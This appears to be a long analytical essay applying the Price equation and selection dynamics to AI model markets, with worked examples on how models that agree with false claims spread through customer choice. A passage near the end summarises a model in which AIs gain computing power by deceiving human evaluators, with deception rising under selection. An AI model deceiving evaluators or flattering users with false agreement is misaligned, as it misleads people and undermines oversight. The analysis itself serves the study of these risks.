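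Frank argues that the equation is pure algebra until someone says what would have happened otherwise. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa used the same algebra to split the difference between two populations' death rates into a part due to age differences and a part due to different death rates at the same age. The selection term likewise gives the change in average agreement that would occur if the models' shares changed while their behaviour stayed fixed. A claim that agreement drives growth requires a different comparison, with how fast C would have grown if it had agreed less often but been otherwise the same. *Beyond formal equivalence*, a review of research on group selection, similarly warns that separate terms in an equation need not correspond to separate causal processes.

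### The dispute over what the equation explains

Biologists disagree about whether the Price equation, as an identity, can explain anything. Martin Nowak and Roger Highfield called it "the mathematical equivalent of a tautology" in a 2011 book, and warned that its users may wrongly believe they have built a model. They cited van Veelen and colleagues, who developed their criticism in *Group selection and inclusive fitness are not equivalent* (2012). Van Veelen's group compared the equation to the footballer Johan Cruyff's advice that a team must always score one goal more than its opponent, which is correct but doesn't help anyone win.

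Frank replied that he had called the equation a mathematical tautology himself in 1995, and had written then that it solves no problem that other methods can't. Much of mathematics rewrites the same thing in different forms, and Frank thinks a form is worth having if it makes calculation easier or reveals a connection. Gardner defends even the football advice, because a child who has never seen a match needs to know that goals decide it. The Price equation similarly defines what selection is, but predictions have to come from models with more specific assumptions.

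*The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory* reports that in 1973 Price himself told the biologist W. D. Hamilton that the equation was less useful than he had thought, because it didn't distinguish selection pressure from properties of the population. For example, a covariance of 0.0216 could mean that growth depends strongly on agreement and the models are fairly similar, or that growth depends weakly on agreement and the models are very different.

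Van Veelen's later work examines the slope, which was supposed to separate these cases. *The problem with the price equation* (2020) argues that the slope has a clear meaning only under restrictive assumptions, such as that fitness actually depends linearly on the trait. Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, demonstrates this with a simulated population of 27,500 parents, whose scores for a set of genes ranged from 0 to 1. The expected number of offspring was 1 plus the square of the score, so the true linear effect was zero. Price's version still balanced, with a slope of 0.984. A version with an added squared term also balanced, and its estimates of 0.040 for the linear effect and 0.944 for the squared effect were close to the true values of 0 and 1.

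Van Veelen concludes that every assumed relation between trait and fitness has a Price-like equation. All of these equations are identities, so Price's isn't preferable just because it always balances, and the choice among them has to rest on ordinary statistical tests. *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, a commentary on this work, welcomes the greater realism but notes that van Veelen's method doesn't predict the outcome of selection either.

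The example with three AI models has the same weakness. Growth rises by 2.0 per unit of agreement from A to B and by 1.5 from B to C. The overall slope of 1.67 falls between these values and depends on how much each model is used. If hardly anyone used C, the slope would be close to 2. It would therefore be a mistake to apply 1.67 to another set of models as a measure of how strongly customers reward agreement.

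Van Veelen's objection doesn't affect the argument about exact copies, which depends only on the covariance. The average goes from 0.190 to 0.209 whether or not the slope means anything. The charge of tautology doesn't affect the argument either, because the argument's conclusion follows from its premises by arithmetic.

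## How far selection can go with a fixed set of models

If models A, B and C keep growing by factors of 1.0, 1.2 and 1.5, the average rate of agreement with false claims rises from 0.190 to 0.292 after five periods and 0.362 after ten. It approaches model C's rate of 0.40 but never passes it.

| Periods | A's share | B's share | C's share | Average rate of agreement | Variance of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
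| 0 | 50.0% | 30.0% | 20.0% | 0.190 | 0.0129 |
| 5 | 18.1% | 27.0% | 54.9% | 0.292 | 0.0154 |
| 10 | 3.6% | 13.4% | 83.0% | 0.362 | 0.0072 |
| 20 | 0.1% | 1.7% | 98.2% | 0.396 | 0.0007 |

To find a model's share after t periods, we multiply its starting share by its growth factor t times, do the same for the other models, and divide by the total. Karev, in *Inhomogeneous maps and mathematical theory of selection*, gives the general formula, which in the notation of the Price equation is:

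q(t) = q(0)wᵗ / Σq(0)wᵗ

When copying is exact and growth factors are constant, the problem of dynamic insufficiency does not arise. A type that starts with a share of zero stays at zero, and in the long run all use goes to the fastest-growing type of those that start above zero.

As C takes over, the differences that selection acts on disappear. In *The signs of change in economic evolution* (2014), Andersen and Holm write that evolution "consumes variance as its fuel" and halts unless innovation or mutation supplies more. In the example, though, the variance rises for the first three periods, to 0.0164, because C starts as a minority and its growth at first makes the mix more even. The average growth factor rises fastest in the third period, by 0.021, and by less than 0.001 in the twenty-first. B gains a little share for two periods and then loses share because the average has passed B's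 own growth factor of 1.2.

In one of Karev's examples, selection never runs out of variation. The growth factors follow a gamma distribution, whose long right-hand tail never quite reaches zero. The average growth factor rises by the same amount every period indefinitely, and its variance rises too. But this requires a starting population that already contains tiny quantities of types with growth factors above any given limit. Any actual list of AI models fails this condition because it has a fastest-growing member.

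### Takeover times

With only two types, the ratio of their shares changes each period by the ratio of their growth factors:

q₁(t)/q₂(t) = q₁(0)/q₂(0) × (w₁/w₂)ᵗ

A type with 1% of use starts at a ratio of 1 to 99 with its rival. If that ratio grows by 10% each period, the type reaches half of all use in about 48 periods. It takes about 11 periods if the ratio grows by 50%, and about 462 if it grows by 1%. If each period is a month, these times are roughly four years, eleven months and 38 years.

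A model's share of use takes as long to grow from 50% to 99% as from 1% to 50%, and very nearly as long to grow from 0.01% to 1%. A model that starts with one use in 10,000 and has a 10% advantage therefore takes 48 periods to reach 1%. The average barely changes during that time, even though selection is as strong as it will be later.

### The limit in bits

A type gains one bit of selection each time its share doubles. Since no share can exceed 100%, a type that starts at share p can gain at most log₂(1/p) bits. This limit is 6.6 bits for a type that starts at 1% and about 20 bits for one that starts at one in a million. Model C started at 20%, so its limit is 2.3 bits, and it has gained 2.1 bits after ten periods.

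These are small amounts of information. Specifying one letter of the alphabet takes 4.7 bits, so 6.6 bits isn't enough to specify two. The weights of a large model take up more than a trillion bits.

However, the limit in bits doesn't restrict how much the average behaviour can change. If C agreed with 95% of false claims instead of 40%, the average would start at 30%, and the same 2.3 bits of selection would raise it to 95%.

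### Johannsen's beans

The Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen used experiments on beans to demonstrate the difference between selection among types and selection within a type. Francis Galton had found that unusually tall parents have children who are also taller than average, but less so than their parents. In *About Darwinism* (1903), Johannsen describes how the mathematician Karl Pearson used such figures to calculate how many generations of selection would shift a whole race to a new type. Johannsen suspected that the populations in these studies were mixtures of several stable types.

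Johannsen worked with the princess bean, which fertilises itself, so all the descendants of one plant have nearly the same genes. He called such a family a pure line. *William Johannsen and the Genotype Concept* (Churchill, 1974) describes how he collected 5,000 beans from a uniform stock in the autumn of 1900 and the next spring planted 100 of average weight, the 25 lightest and the 25 heaviest. Beans for related trials brought the number of parents to 287. The offspring of unusually heavy or light beans differed from the average in the same direction as their parents but by less, as Galton would have predicted.

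In 1902 Johannsen planted all the beans from 19 of the new plants, which gave him 19 lines with known parents and grandparents. Within a line, the weight of the mother bean did not significantly affect the average weight of its offspring. According to LON-CAPA's *The Behaviour of Genes in Populations*, he also planted the lightest and heaviest beans of pure lines for several generations without changing their average weight. Pearson dismissed the work as statistically incompetent, but in 1906 Johannsen reported three more generations of selection within lines, with the same result.

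Selection did work in the variety as a whole. In a table that LON-CAPA reproduces from Johannsen, mother beans of about 0.2 grams had offspring that averaged 0.44 grams, and those of about 0.7 grams had offspring that averaged 0.56. The average for all the offspring was 0.48. A farmer who planted only the heaviest beans would have harvested heavier ones, because heavy beans more often came from heavy lines. Roll-Hansen (2009) reports in *Sources of Wilhelm Johannsen's Genotype Theory* that Johannsen explained Galton's results in the same way, saying that selection had increased the proportion of some types and reduced that of others.

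A model version is like a pure line, and its instances are like the beans on one plant. Beans from the same plant differ in weight because some pods get more nutrients than others, and instances of the same model also give different answers. Suppose a company runs a thousand instances of model B for a day, finds the ten that agreed with the fewest false claims, and starts a thousand new instances from copies of those ten. The new instances will agree with 20% of false claims, as the original thousand did. To lower the rate by selection, the company has to shift use to model A.

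### Traits that copying keeps together

The review *Digitalizing breeding in plants* notes that pure lines are also valuable to breeders as material for crosses. Crossing can take a population well beyond its starting range even without mutation. Suppose 100 genes affect a plant's height, each in a tall or a short version, and every plant has an even chance of getting either version of each gene. The tallest of a thousand plants will have about 66 tall versions. If plants only copy themselves, selection for height can't go further than that. If they interbreed, offspring can inherit different tall versions from each parent, and selection can eventually bring all 100 together in one plant.

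Copying existing AI models never produces a new one. If one model is cheap and another is careful, customers can switch between them, but copying won't combine the two traits. A developer could try to merge the two models' weights, or an operator could build a service that sends easy questions to the cheap model and hard ones to the careful one. Either would add a new type and so count as mutation.

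For the same reason, exact copying never separates a harmful trait from a popular one. C's agreement with false claims stays linked to its friendliness for as long as C lasts. In an interbreeding species, by contrast, repeated mixing of genes tends to separate two traits if different genes cause them, so selection for one gradually stops favouring the other.

### A wide starting range

Even when copying is exact, selection can have an enormous effect if the starting population is large and varied. In *The Age of Em* (2016), Robin Hanson imagines an economy that depends on emulations, which are human minds running on computers, like Bostrom's uploads. Employers can copy any emulation as often as they like, so Hanson expects them to make very many copies of a few highly productive people and ignore almost everyone else.

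For a rough idea of the effect, suppose employers copy only the 1,000 most suitable of 8 billion people. That is one person in 8 million, or about 23 bits of selection. If suitability follows a bell curve, the average emulation will be more than five standard deviations above the average human. In height, that is like going from an average man to one of about 2.1 metres. No mutation is necessary, and no emulation is more suitable than the best person scanned. (In Hanson's scenario emulations also go on learning, and an employer can train one before copying it, so selection isn't the only source of change.)

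Far fewer AI models than people exist, so choosing among them involves fewer bits of selection.

### When growth factors change

The takeover times above assume that one type keeps the same advantage throughout. They still hold if demand slows for all types equally.

When a model's growth depends on its own share of use, which model wins can depend on history as well as on the models' traits. A popular model may attract more add-on tools, and more workers will know how to use it. Suppose A's growth factor is 1.0 plus half its share, and B's is 1.1 plus half its share. From an equal start, B grows faster and takes over. But if A starts with 70% of use, it grows by a factor of 1.35 and B by only 1.25, so A takes over. A needs to start with more than 60% of use to win.

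Popularity can also slow growth, for instance if heavy use makes a service sluggish or if customers want a second supplier. Suppose A's growth factor is 1.5 minus half its share, and B's is 1.6 minus half its share. Their shares will settle at 40% and 60%, where both grow by a factor of 1.3. The models still differ, but selection has stopped because neither grows faster than the other.

Separate niches also preserve variety. Suppose hospitals and programmers each account for half of all AI use, and hospitals can't use C because it doesn't meet their privacy rules. C will take over among programmers, while B, the faster-growing of the other two, will take over in hospitals. The market will still have two models even when selection within each niche is complete, and the average rate of agreement will approach 0.30 instead of 0.40.

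Andersen and Holm call selection "diversifying" when it promotes the coexistence of different kinds of behaviour, and they identify it by a positive effect of selection on the variance of a trait. Over a short time, a positive effect alone does not always mean that different kinds will coexist. In the three-model example, selection increases the variance for three periods, even though it will eventually eliminate every model except C.

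Chance matters more when there are few buyers. Suppose model X is slightly better than model Y, so that each buyer has a 55% chance of choosing X. With 10,000 independent buyers of equal size, X will almost certainly get more than half of the market. With ten such buyers, Y has a 26% chance of getting more than half.

Luck can also remove a better model for good. Suppose ten buyers each choose a model every period by copying a random buyer's choice from the previous period, with a 10% tilt towards the better model. By a standard approximation from population genetics, a better model that starts with one buyer takes over about one time in five and otherwise disappears. Even if two models are equally good, one will eventually have all ten buyers.

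### How copying preserves gains

Exact copying prevents new types from arising, but also prevents the loss of good ones. When copying is inexact, the fastest-growing type may lose because too many of its offspring are worse than it is. Biologists call this "survival of the flattest". Harris pictures fitness as a landscape where a narrow peak is a type that a small mutation can ruin and a broad peak is one that tolerates mutation.

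Harris gives a formula for the fraction of a peak's height that remains as long-run growth. In a landscape with two dimensions of genetic variation, that fraction is about 38% for a peak as wide as a typical mutation and about 90% for one ten times as wide. A narrow peak with a growth factor of 2 therefore has a long-run growth factor of 0.76, lower than the 0.90 of a wide peak with a growth factor of 1. With exact copying, both peaks keep their full height, so the narrow one grows faster.

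The same principle explains a result from Harris. When AIs design their own successors, average fitness converges to its highest reachable value, as long as fitness has an upper limit and every AI may start a line of exact copies. Any other successor in Harris's model is a new program, so without copies, a good design is lost if none of its successors is equally good.

Harris calls the copying condition η-locking. Every program must have at least a fixed probability η of producing a "locked" copy of itself, which has the same fitness and only produces copies of itself. The result holds for any η above zero. It also holds if no program reaches the highest value, as long as some come arbitrarily close to it.

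To prove convergence, Harris picks any fitness level slightly below the maximum. Some program eventually exceeds that level, and its locked copies then multiply at the same high rate forever. Unlocked programs above the level keep losing at least a fraction η of their offspring to locked lines, so they and the less fit programs grow more slowly than the locked copies. Even though the AIs in this model can redesign themselves, exact copies of high-fitness programs eventually make up almost the whole population.

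The guarantee is weaker when copies need not be exact. Suppose every program has a probability of at least η of producing a successor as fit as itself, but that successor need not be a locked copy. Harris proves that the long-run geometric average of the population's fitness is then at least η times the maximum. If η is 0.1, this guarantees only a tenth of the maximum, and the population's fitness may rise and fall indefinitely.

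Locked copies also offer less protection if fitness has no upper limit. A new program can then be so much fitter than all earlier ones that its offspring far outnumber every stored line, even if most of those offspring are useless. In Harris's example, average fitness grows without limit while a large fraction of the population has zero fitness.

High average fitness doesn't guarantee safety either. Harris notes that if a single bad program can cause a catastrophe, it may not help that nearly all the others are good. Losing models can also stay in use. After twenty periods, A still accounts for about one use in 1,350. If such a model were dangerous, someone would have to withdraw it.

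Harris also considers AIs that gain computing power partly through real capability and partly by deceiving the people who evaluate them. In this model, the two contributions add together, and a program's skill at deception does not affect how capable its successors are. If η-locking holds and fitness has an upper limit, both capability and deception then rise to their highest reachable values.

With a fixed set of models, the result can be worse, because selection can't combine the best capability with the most effective deception. Suppose capability adds 0.9 to model X's growth factor and deception adds 0.1, while capability adds 0.6 to model Y's and deception adds 0.5. Y grows by a factor of 1.1 and X by 1.0, so Y gradually displaces X. If they started with equal shares, deception's average contribution rises from 0.3 to 0.5, and capability's falls from 0.75 to 0.6.

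Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement. AIs might still exploit flaws in the tests, but they would no longer gain by fooling human evaluators. If growth in the example depended on capability alone, X would take over.

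## What is being counted: labs, models and configurations

The examples so far treated each model as one type and took its share of use as given. Real figures are grouped by company, model version or customer, and measure use in people, dollars or tokens (the words and pieces of words that a model reads and writes). The choice of grouping and measure affects how much selection an analyst finds, and sometimes whether a trait seems to be spreading or declining.

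### From labs down to instances

A lab such as Anthropic or OpenAI sells several families of models, and each family has several versions. Customers run each version in many configurations, with many instances of each configuration. An analyst can treat any of these as the types being counted.

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*, quotes figures from the card company Ramp on what its business customers spent on Anthropic's models in July 2026. Opus 4.8 accounted for 28.0% of the spending, and at least nine other versions had smaller shares. Five versions of Opus together accounted for 40.8%, including 3.5% for Opus 5, which came out on July 24.

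If each version is a type, Opus 5 is a mutation, because it did not exist when the month began. If each family is a type, the arrival of Opus 5 changes how the Opus family behaves, so its effect belongs in the transmission term. If each lab is a type, a customer's move from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 also belongs in that term, because it can change the average behaviour of Anthropic's models but not Anthropic's share. Exact copying therefore removes the transmission term only if everything within a type behaves the same.

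Treating instances as types causes the opposite problem. As with Johannsen's beans, selecting the instances of model B that happen to agree least with false claims has no lasting effect. If the selected instances agree with 12% of false claims instead of the usual 20%, the selection term is −0.08. The transmission term is then +0.08, because their copies go back to 20%.

Counting versions in a fixed configuration avoids both problems, but published figures are rarely that detailed. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) tracks weekly use by version on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can switch among most developers' models by changing one line of text. It also divides use into twelve categories, and programming accounts for half of the tokens that OpenRouter classifies. A model may agree with false claims more often in trivia than in programming. If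 so, a shift from one task to the other can change the average rate of agreement even if every version keeps its share of use.

### Tokens, people and money

Whether Anthropic or OpenAI was the larger lab in mid-2026 depends on whether size is measured by revenue or users. Anthropic's revenue passed OpenAI's for the first time in the second quarter, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Beats OpenAI in Revenue for First Time* (2026). But Anthropic's Claude had far fewer weekly users than OpenAI's ChatGPT, which had close to a billion in July, according to Hess's *OpenAI's ChatGPT about to reach 1B weekly users* (2026).

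Selection depends on growth, however, and the larger lab may not be growing faster. Willison puts annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) at $65 billion for Anthropic in July and just over $40 billion for OpenAI in August. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives $81 billion and about $70 billion for late November. Anthropic was still ahead, but its revenue had grown by about 25% and OpenAI's by roughly 70%. An analyst who measures growth by revenue would conclude that OpenAI was gaining share in those months.

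Two measures can also disagree about the direction of selection. Suppose model D agrees with 10% of false claims and attracts many casual users, while model E agrees with 30% and has a few heavy users who give it longer and longer jobs:

| Measure | D's use | E's use | Average rate of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 80 million → 120 million | 20 million → 20 million | 14.0% → 12.9% |
| Tokens | 40 trillion → 44 trillion | 60 trillion → 96 trillion | 22.0% → 23.7% |

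Agreement with false claims becomes less common if models are weighted by their number of users, but more common if they are weighted by the number of tokens they produce. Both calculations are correct. Weighting by users describes the model that a typical user has, while weighting by tokens describes the model that produces a typical piece of text.

Price differences in real markets make such conflicts likely. According to *State of AI* (2026), proprietary models from OpenAI and Anthropic are expensive and heavily used on OpenRouter, while open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen are cheap and also process large volumes. A model that costs a hundredth as much per token needs a hundred times as many tokens to earn the same revenue. *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure* (2026) measures requests, tokens and dollars separately for the same use. It reports that four headline findings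 of earlier work, which relied on posted prices and total token counts alone, change when actual spending and individual users can be observed.

Every measure favours some kinds of model. Counting tokens gives more weight to models that write long answers or reason at length first. Revenue leaves out people who use a model for free. The number of running copies is a poor measure of how much a model is used, since one copy can serve many people at once while another sits idle. Computing time gives more weight to large models, and it falls when engineers make the software faster, even if customers use the model just as much.

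Any measure of a version's growth has to be relative to the market. OpenRouter's weekly volume grew nearly 14,000-fold, from 12 billion tokens in February 2024 to 164 trillion in October 2026. A version whose use grew a thousandfold in that time would have kept only about 7% of its original share. For this reason, *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* tracks each version's share of revenue and treats the growth of the market separately.

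The best measure depends on the harm. For agreement with false claims, it is the number of false claims that people put to each model, as in the example of models A and B. For willingness to help with hacking, it might be the number of requests for such help, which could be a tiny and unusual part of all use. Few published statistics cover either, so analysts use tokens or revenue instead and have to assume that the relevant requests grow in proportion.

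### What an exact copy keeps constant

Exact copies of a model have the same weights, but their behaviour also depends on the configuration. Suppose a company offers one model in two configurations. As a plain chatbot, it agrees with 30% of false claims. With a search tool and a system prompt (standing instructions from the operator) telling it to check facts, it agrees with 10%. The plain chatbot accounts for 60% of use, so the average is 22%. If use of the fact-checker doubles and use of the chatbot stays level, the average falls to 18.6%, though every copy still has the same weights.

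If we treat configurations as the types, this fall of 3.4 percentage points is entirely due to selection. If we use weights instead, there is only one type, so there is no selection and the whole fall goes into the transmission term. Configurations are the better choice here because a system prompt is also a file that people can copy exactly, and the fact-checker spread without changing, just as model B did.

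If the company instead rewrites the chatbot's instructions, the change is a transmission effect when the revised chatbot counts as a continuation of the old one, as model C did earlier, and a mutation when it counts as a new type. It isn't selection in either case, and the average is the same. Matching weights alone don't make the revised chatbot an exact copy of the old one.

A model's behaviour can also change with what people ask it. A standard test with fixed questions would remove this effect, but models may behave differently in the test than in use.

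*Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models* (Dalla Riva, 2026) proves a limit on how far a prompt can change what fixed weights do. If a model gives the same output for text from either of two situations, whatever other text accompanies it, then no prompt can make the model distinguish the two. Prompting can only select among distinctions that the weights can already make. Step-by-step reasoning can make those distinctions easier to use, but it doesn't add any. The proof assumes that the evidence about each situation stays fixed, so a search tool can still help by bringing in new evidence.

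Some customers adjust the model itself for their task, often by training a small set of extra weights called an adapter. Dalla Riva treats this as a change to the model (a mutation, in the terms used here), so the limit on prompts doesn't apply.

Memory is harder to classify, because its classification depends on what new instances receive. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law* (Frank, 2025) distinguishes learning that passes to offspring from learning that doesn't. In a classic simulation by Hinton and Nowlan, individuals inherit a string of 20 bits and then try random changes to it during their lives. Those that hit on a target string leave more offspring, so learning affects which strings spread, but the offspring inherit the original string without the learned changes.

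Similarly, an AI assistant may learn a customer's habits and forget them when the conversation ends. What it learns may bring the model more business and so raise its growth factor, but the next instance starts from the same point as the last. If the company saves what the assistant learned and loads it into new instances, later instances differ from earlier ones, and the difference belongs in the transmission term. If the company instead saves the memory once and copies it unchanged, the model with that memory is a new type, and selection can act on it as on any other type.

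### Selection between labs and within them

An analyst doesn't have to choose between labs and models, because the Price equation can handle both at once. Suppose two labs sell two models each:

| Lab | Model | Share of use | Rate of agreement with false claims | Growth factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | X1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| X | X2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| Y | Y1 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Y | Y2 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1.2 |

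Write W for a lab's growth factor and Z for the average rate of agreement across its models. The one-level equation, with labs as types and both sides multiplied by the average growth factor, is:

w̄Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z) + E[WΔZ]

For each lab, WΔZ has the same form as the left-hand side, an average growth factor multiplied by a change in an average trait. As Frank shows, the equation can therefore be applied again to the models inside each lab. Exact copying means that no model's own rate changes, so only a covariance remains at the lower level:

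Δz̄ = Cov(W, Z)/w̄ + E[Cov_lab(w, z)]/w̄

Here Cov_lab is the covariance among one lab's models, and E averages over labs according to their starting shares.

Lab X starts with 60% of use, an average rate of agreement of 0.167 and a growth factor of 1.167. Lab Y starts with 40% of use, an average rate of agreement of 0.275 and a growth factor of 0.9. The average growth factor, weighted by share, is 1.06. For two groups, the covariance between growth and agreement is the product of their shares, the difference in growth and the difference in agreement, which is 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.267 × (−0.108) = −0.0069. Dividing by 1.06 gives a between-lab part of −0.0065. It is negative because Lab X, whose models agree less often, is gaining share, which lowers the average rate of agreement.

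Inside each lab, use is moving to the model that agrees more often. The covariance is 0.0222 in lab X and 0.0225 in lab Y. Weighting these by the labs' shares and dividing by 1.06 gives (0.6 × 0.0222 + 0.4 × 0.0225)/1.06 = +0.0211. The total change is +0.0145, so the average rate of agreement rises from 0.210 to about 0.225, even though the lab with the lower average is gaining share.

Neither lab has changed a model, but figures for whole labs alone give a selection term of −0.0065 and a transmission term of +0.0211. Someone with only those figures might naturally conclude that customers prefer the less agreeable lab but that both labs are retraining their models to agree more.

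The result of this calculation depends on how the labs are weighted. Lab X's average rises by 0.0190 and lab Y's by 0.0250, and weighting these by starting share gives 0.0214, which is slightly too high. *Cultural multilevel selection of institutions for sustainable social metabolism* (2026) applies the two-level equation to simulated communities that share resources. It explains that the parts add up only if groups are weighted by size and individual fitness is measured relative to the whole population's average, not the group's. In the example, this is the same as weighting the two labs' changes by their final shares of 66% and 34%.

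The division into groups is also a choice. Frank points out that any label can define a group, even if the members have nothing to do with each other. Suppose X1 and Y1 are small models and X2 and Y2 are large ones. If we group the four by size, the between-group part is +0.0215 and the within-group part is −0.0070. The signs have swapped, but the total is still +0.0145. On a long dispute in biology, Gardner similarly argues that selection among groups and selection among relatives are two ways of describing the same process.

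A positive between-lab part also doesn't prove that anyone chooses by lab. If customers look only at individual models and prefer agreeable ones, a lab with more agreeable models will grow faster, and the between-lab part will be positive. *The Group-Level Consequences of Sexual Conflict in Multigroup Populations*, a study of aggressive mating among males in separate pools, raises this problem. It instead fits each male's fitness to both his own aggression and his pool's average, and counts only the effect of the pool's average as group selection.

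By that method, growth across the four models rises by about 0.18 for each 10 points of a model's own rate of agreement and falls by about 0.43 for each 10 points of its lab's average. But two labs are too few to show that the lab's average causes the fall.

A lab's fitness can mean the average growth of its models, as in the calculation above, or the lab's ability to give rise to new labs. *The role of the ecological scaffold*, a paper on altruism in microbes, similarly distinguishes the average fitness of a group's members from the group's ability to reproduce as a group. A shrinking lab whose former employees founded three similar labs would be fit in the second sense, much like the corporations with spin-offs that Yudkowsky considered.

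### Models as lineages

Dalla Riva treats the whole trained model as the organism and traces lineages in which each model is the basis for the next. Adjusting weights during training counts as an organism's development, not evolution. Reproduction includes further training, distillation (training a model on another's outputs) and training a next generation. By this measure, a model with a billion users has few offspring if no developer builds on it.

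Under the following conditions, standard equations for selection and mutation predict how a population of such lineages will change:

- Each model's weights stay fixed while it is in use.
- A model's expected fitness depends only on how well it performs in deployment, and not on how common it or its rivals are.
- Developers choose models as parents in proportion to their fitness.
- Successors inherit what their parents can distinguish, apart from mutations with set probabilities.
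- The next generation depends only on the present one, not on earlier history.

The mix of tasks must also stay roughly the same over the period. Forecasts need these conditions, although the Price equation itself does not.

Exact copying automatically satisfies the conditions on fixed weights and inheritance, with every mutation probability set to zero. It doesn't stop fitness from depending on popularity. Dalla Riva names three serious failures: fitness that depends strongly on which other models are present, tasks that change quickly, and engineers who change what the models are for. The paper says its assumptions are "more plausible in controlled microgpt populations than in commercial LLM markets". (Microgpt is a tiny language model.)

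In one of the paper's experiments with such models, the inherited trait was a training recipe, specifically the fraction of bracketed computer code in the training text. Recipes whose models were better at telling valid code from code with scrambled brackets had more offspring. Over 25 generations, the average fraction rose from 0.47 to 0.89. The experimenter chose the measure of fitness and kept it constant, which no one can do for a commercial market.

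### Instances that fail together

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, count AI instances by computing power. One instance is the amount needed to run one copy of a reference model, so a model that needs ten times as much counts as ten instances. Instances with the same inherited policy, such as those of a model family, form a lineage. Each lineage inherits a probability of taking an "aligned" action, which helps humans but somewhat reduces the lineage's own growth. Two instances with the same inherited probability can therefore act differently.

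Instances of a lineage share weights and infrastructure, so one fault can stop all of them, and a million copies offer no more protection against such a fault than one. If use of a model grows by a factor of 1.5 in one period and 0.5 in the next, the average factor is 1.0, but the model ends with only 75% of its original use. Lo and Zhao therefore predict the winner from the average logarithm of the growth factor, which accounts for this compounding.

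In their model, humans can restore instances after a shared failure and may favour those that helped them. A lineage does best if some of its instances help and the rest concentrate on growth, because the helpers insure it against such a failure. This works only if instances act independently, because a lineage whose instances all do the same thing in each generation can't mix the two behaviours at any one time.

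Whether instances act independently or all together can decide whether selection favours helping. Suppose each generation has a 5% chance of a shared failure, helping reduces an instance's growth by 10%, and humans restore only helpers, while the lineage can restore its own instances at 30% of the rate that humans can. By Lo and Zhao's formulas, the favoured probability of helping is about 21% if instances act independently and zero if they all act together.

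Lo and Zhao's result on what happens when human control ends agrees with the limit for a fixed set of models, because selection can't create a type that is missing. They caution that their model leaves out the organisations that develop and deploy AI, through which selection works in practice.

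## How much diversity the AI market holds

Selection can act only on differences among the models that people use. Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, listed about 1.86 million of them in July 2025. But selection among them can change very little if most have hardly any users or if they all behave alike.

### Number, evenness and variance

"Diversity" can refer to how many models are on offer, how evenly people use them, or how much they differ in some trait when each counts in proportion to its use. Only the last, the use-weighted variance, enters the Price equation.

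The effective number of models measures how evenly use is spread across models. It is one divided by the sum of the squares of each model's share of use. For shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the squares add up to 0.30, so the effective number is about 3.3. This means use is as concentrated as if it were spread equally across 3.3 models. Adding a thousand models with almost no users would barely change this figure.

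The effective number of models can be large even when the variance is zero. If 300 equally used models all agree with 20% of false claims, the effective number is 300, but selection can't change the rate of agreement. If there are only two equally used models, and one agrees with 10% of false claims and the other with 30%, the variance is 0.01 and selection can change the rate.

Concentration does reduce variance, though. If a trait is unrelated to popularity, then on average:

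use-weighted variance = variance among models × (1 − 1/N)

Here N is the effective number, and the variance among models counts every model equally. If one model gets all the use, N is 1 and no variance remains. Two equally used models keep half of the variance, six keep 83% and 300 keep 99.7%. Going from six models to 300 raises the remaining variance by only a fifth. Once a market has a handful of well-used models, the size of the differences between them matters much more than their number.

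The variance in growth also limits how far a trait's average can move in one period, because the covariance between growth and the trait can't exceed the product of their standard deviations. A standard deviation is the square root of a variance, and roughly the typical distance from the average. For models A, B and C, the standard deviation of growth was 0.19 and average growth was 1.16, so a trait's average can move in one period by at most 0.19/1.16, or about 16%, of the trait's standard deviation. If that standard deviation is ten percentage points, the average can move by at most 1.6 points.

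### How concentrated use is

*State of AI* covers more than 100 trillion tokens of use on OpenRouter, mostly from November 2024 to November 2025. The researchers could see each request's model, time and token count, but not its text. At the time, OpenRouter offered more than 300 models from over 60 providers. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, grew to about a third of all tokens by late 2025. Open-weight models from Chinese developers rose from as little as 1.2% of all tokens in one week of late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025.

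Use of open models also became more evenly spread. At first, two DeepSeek models accounted for over half of it, but by the end of the period no model had more than a quarter. Over the whole year, token use among the ten largest developers of open models was as concentrated as if about 4.2 developers had equal shares.

These figures probably overstate how evenly use is spread in the wider market. OpenRouter attracts developers who want to switch easily among suppliers, whereas an office worker may use whatever assistant the employer has bought. The data also leave out the models, often small ones, that people run on their own machines. Three of the five authors work for OpenRouter, whose business depends on customers wanting more than one model, and the other two work for the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

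By mid-2026, open-weight models accounted for 69.1% of the OpenRouter tokens that could be assigned to a named model, according to the venture investor Tunguz (2026). In the week beginning October 19, DeepSeek's models received 26.5% of text requests on OpenRouter, OpenAI's 18.5%, Z.ai's 10.7% and Anthropic's 5.5%. The full list of shares gives an effective number of about 6.1 developers.

Consumer chatbots are more concentrated. Momentic's *Top AI Chatbots by Market Share November 2026* (2026), which uses estimates from the web-analytics company Similarweb, gives ChatGPT 56.6% of October visits to the seven largest chatbot websites, Google's Gemini 24.7% and Claude 11.7%. This is about as concentrated as a market split equally among 2.5 services. ChatGPT used to be further ahead. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year* reports that Gemini's share rose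 from 7.3% to 26.7% as ChatGPT's fell, and Similarweb's *AI Search Stats 2026* (2026) reports a similar fall for ChatGPT, from about 76% to 53%.

| Measure of use | Period | Largest share | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visits to chatbot websites | mid-2025 | ChatGPT, 77.6% | 1.6 |
| Visits to chatbot websites | mid-2026 | ChatGPT, 53.7% | 2.7 |
| Visits to chatbot websites | October 2026 | ChatGPT, 56.6% | 2.5 |
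| Requests on OpenRouter, by developer | October 2026 | DeepSeek, 26.5% | 6.1 |

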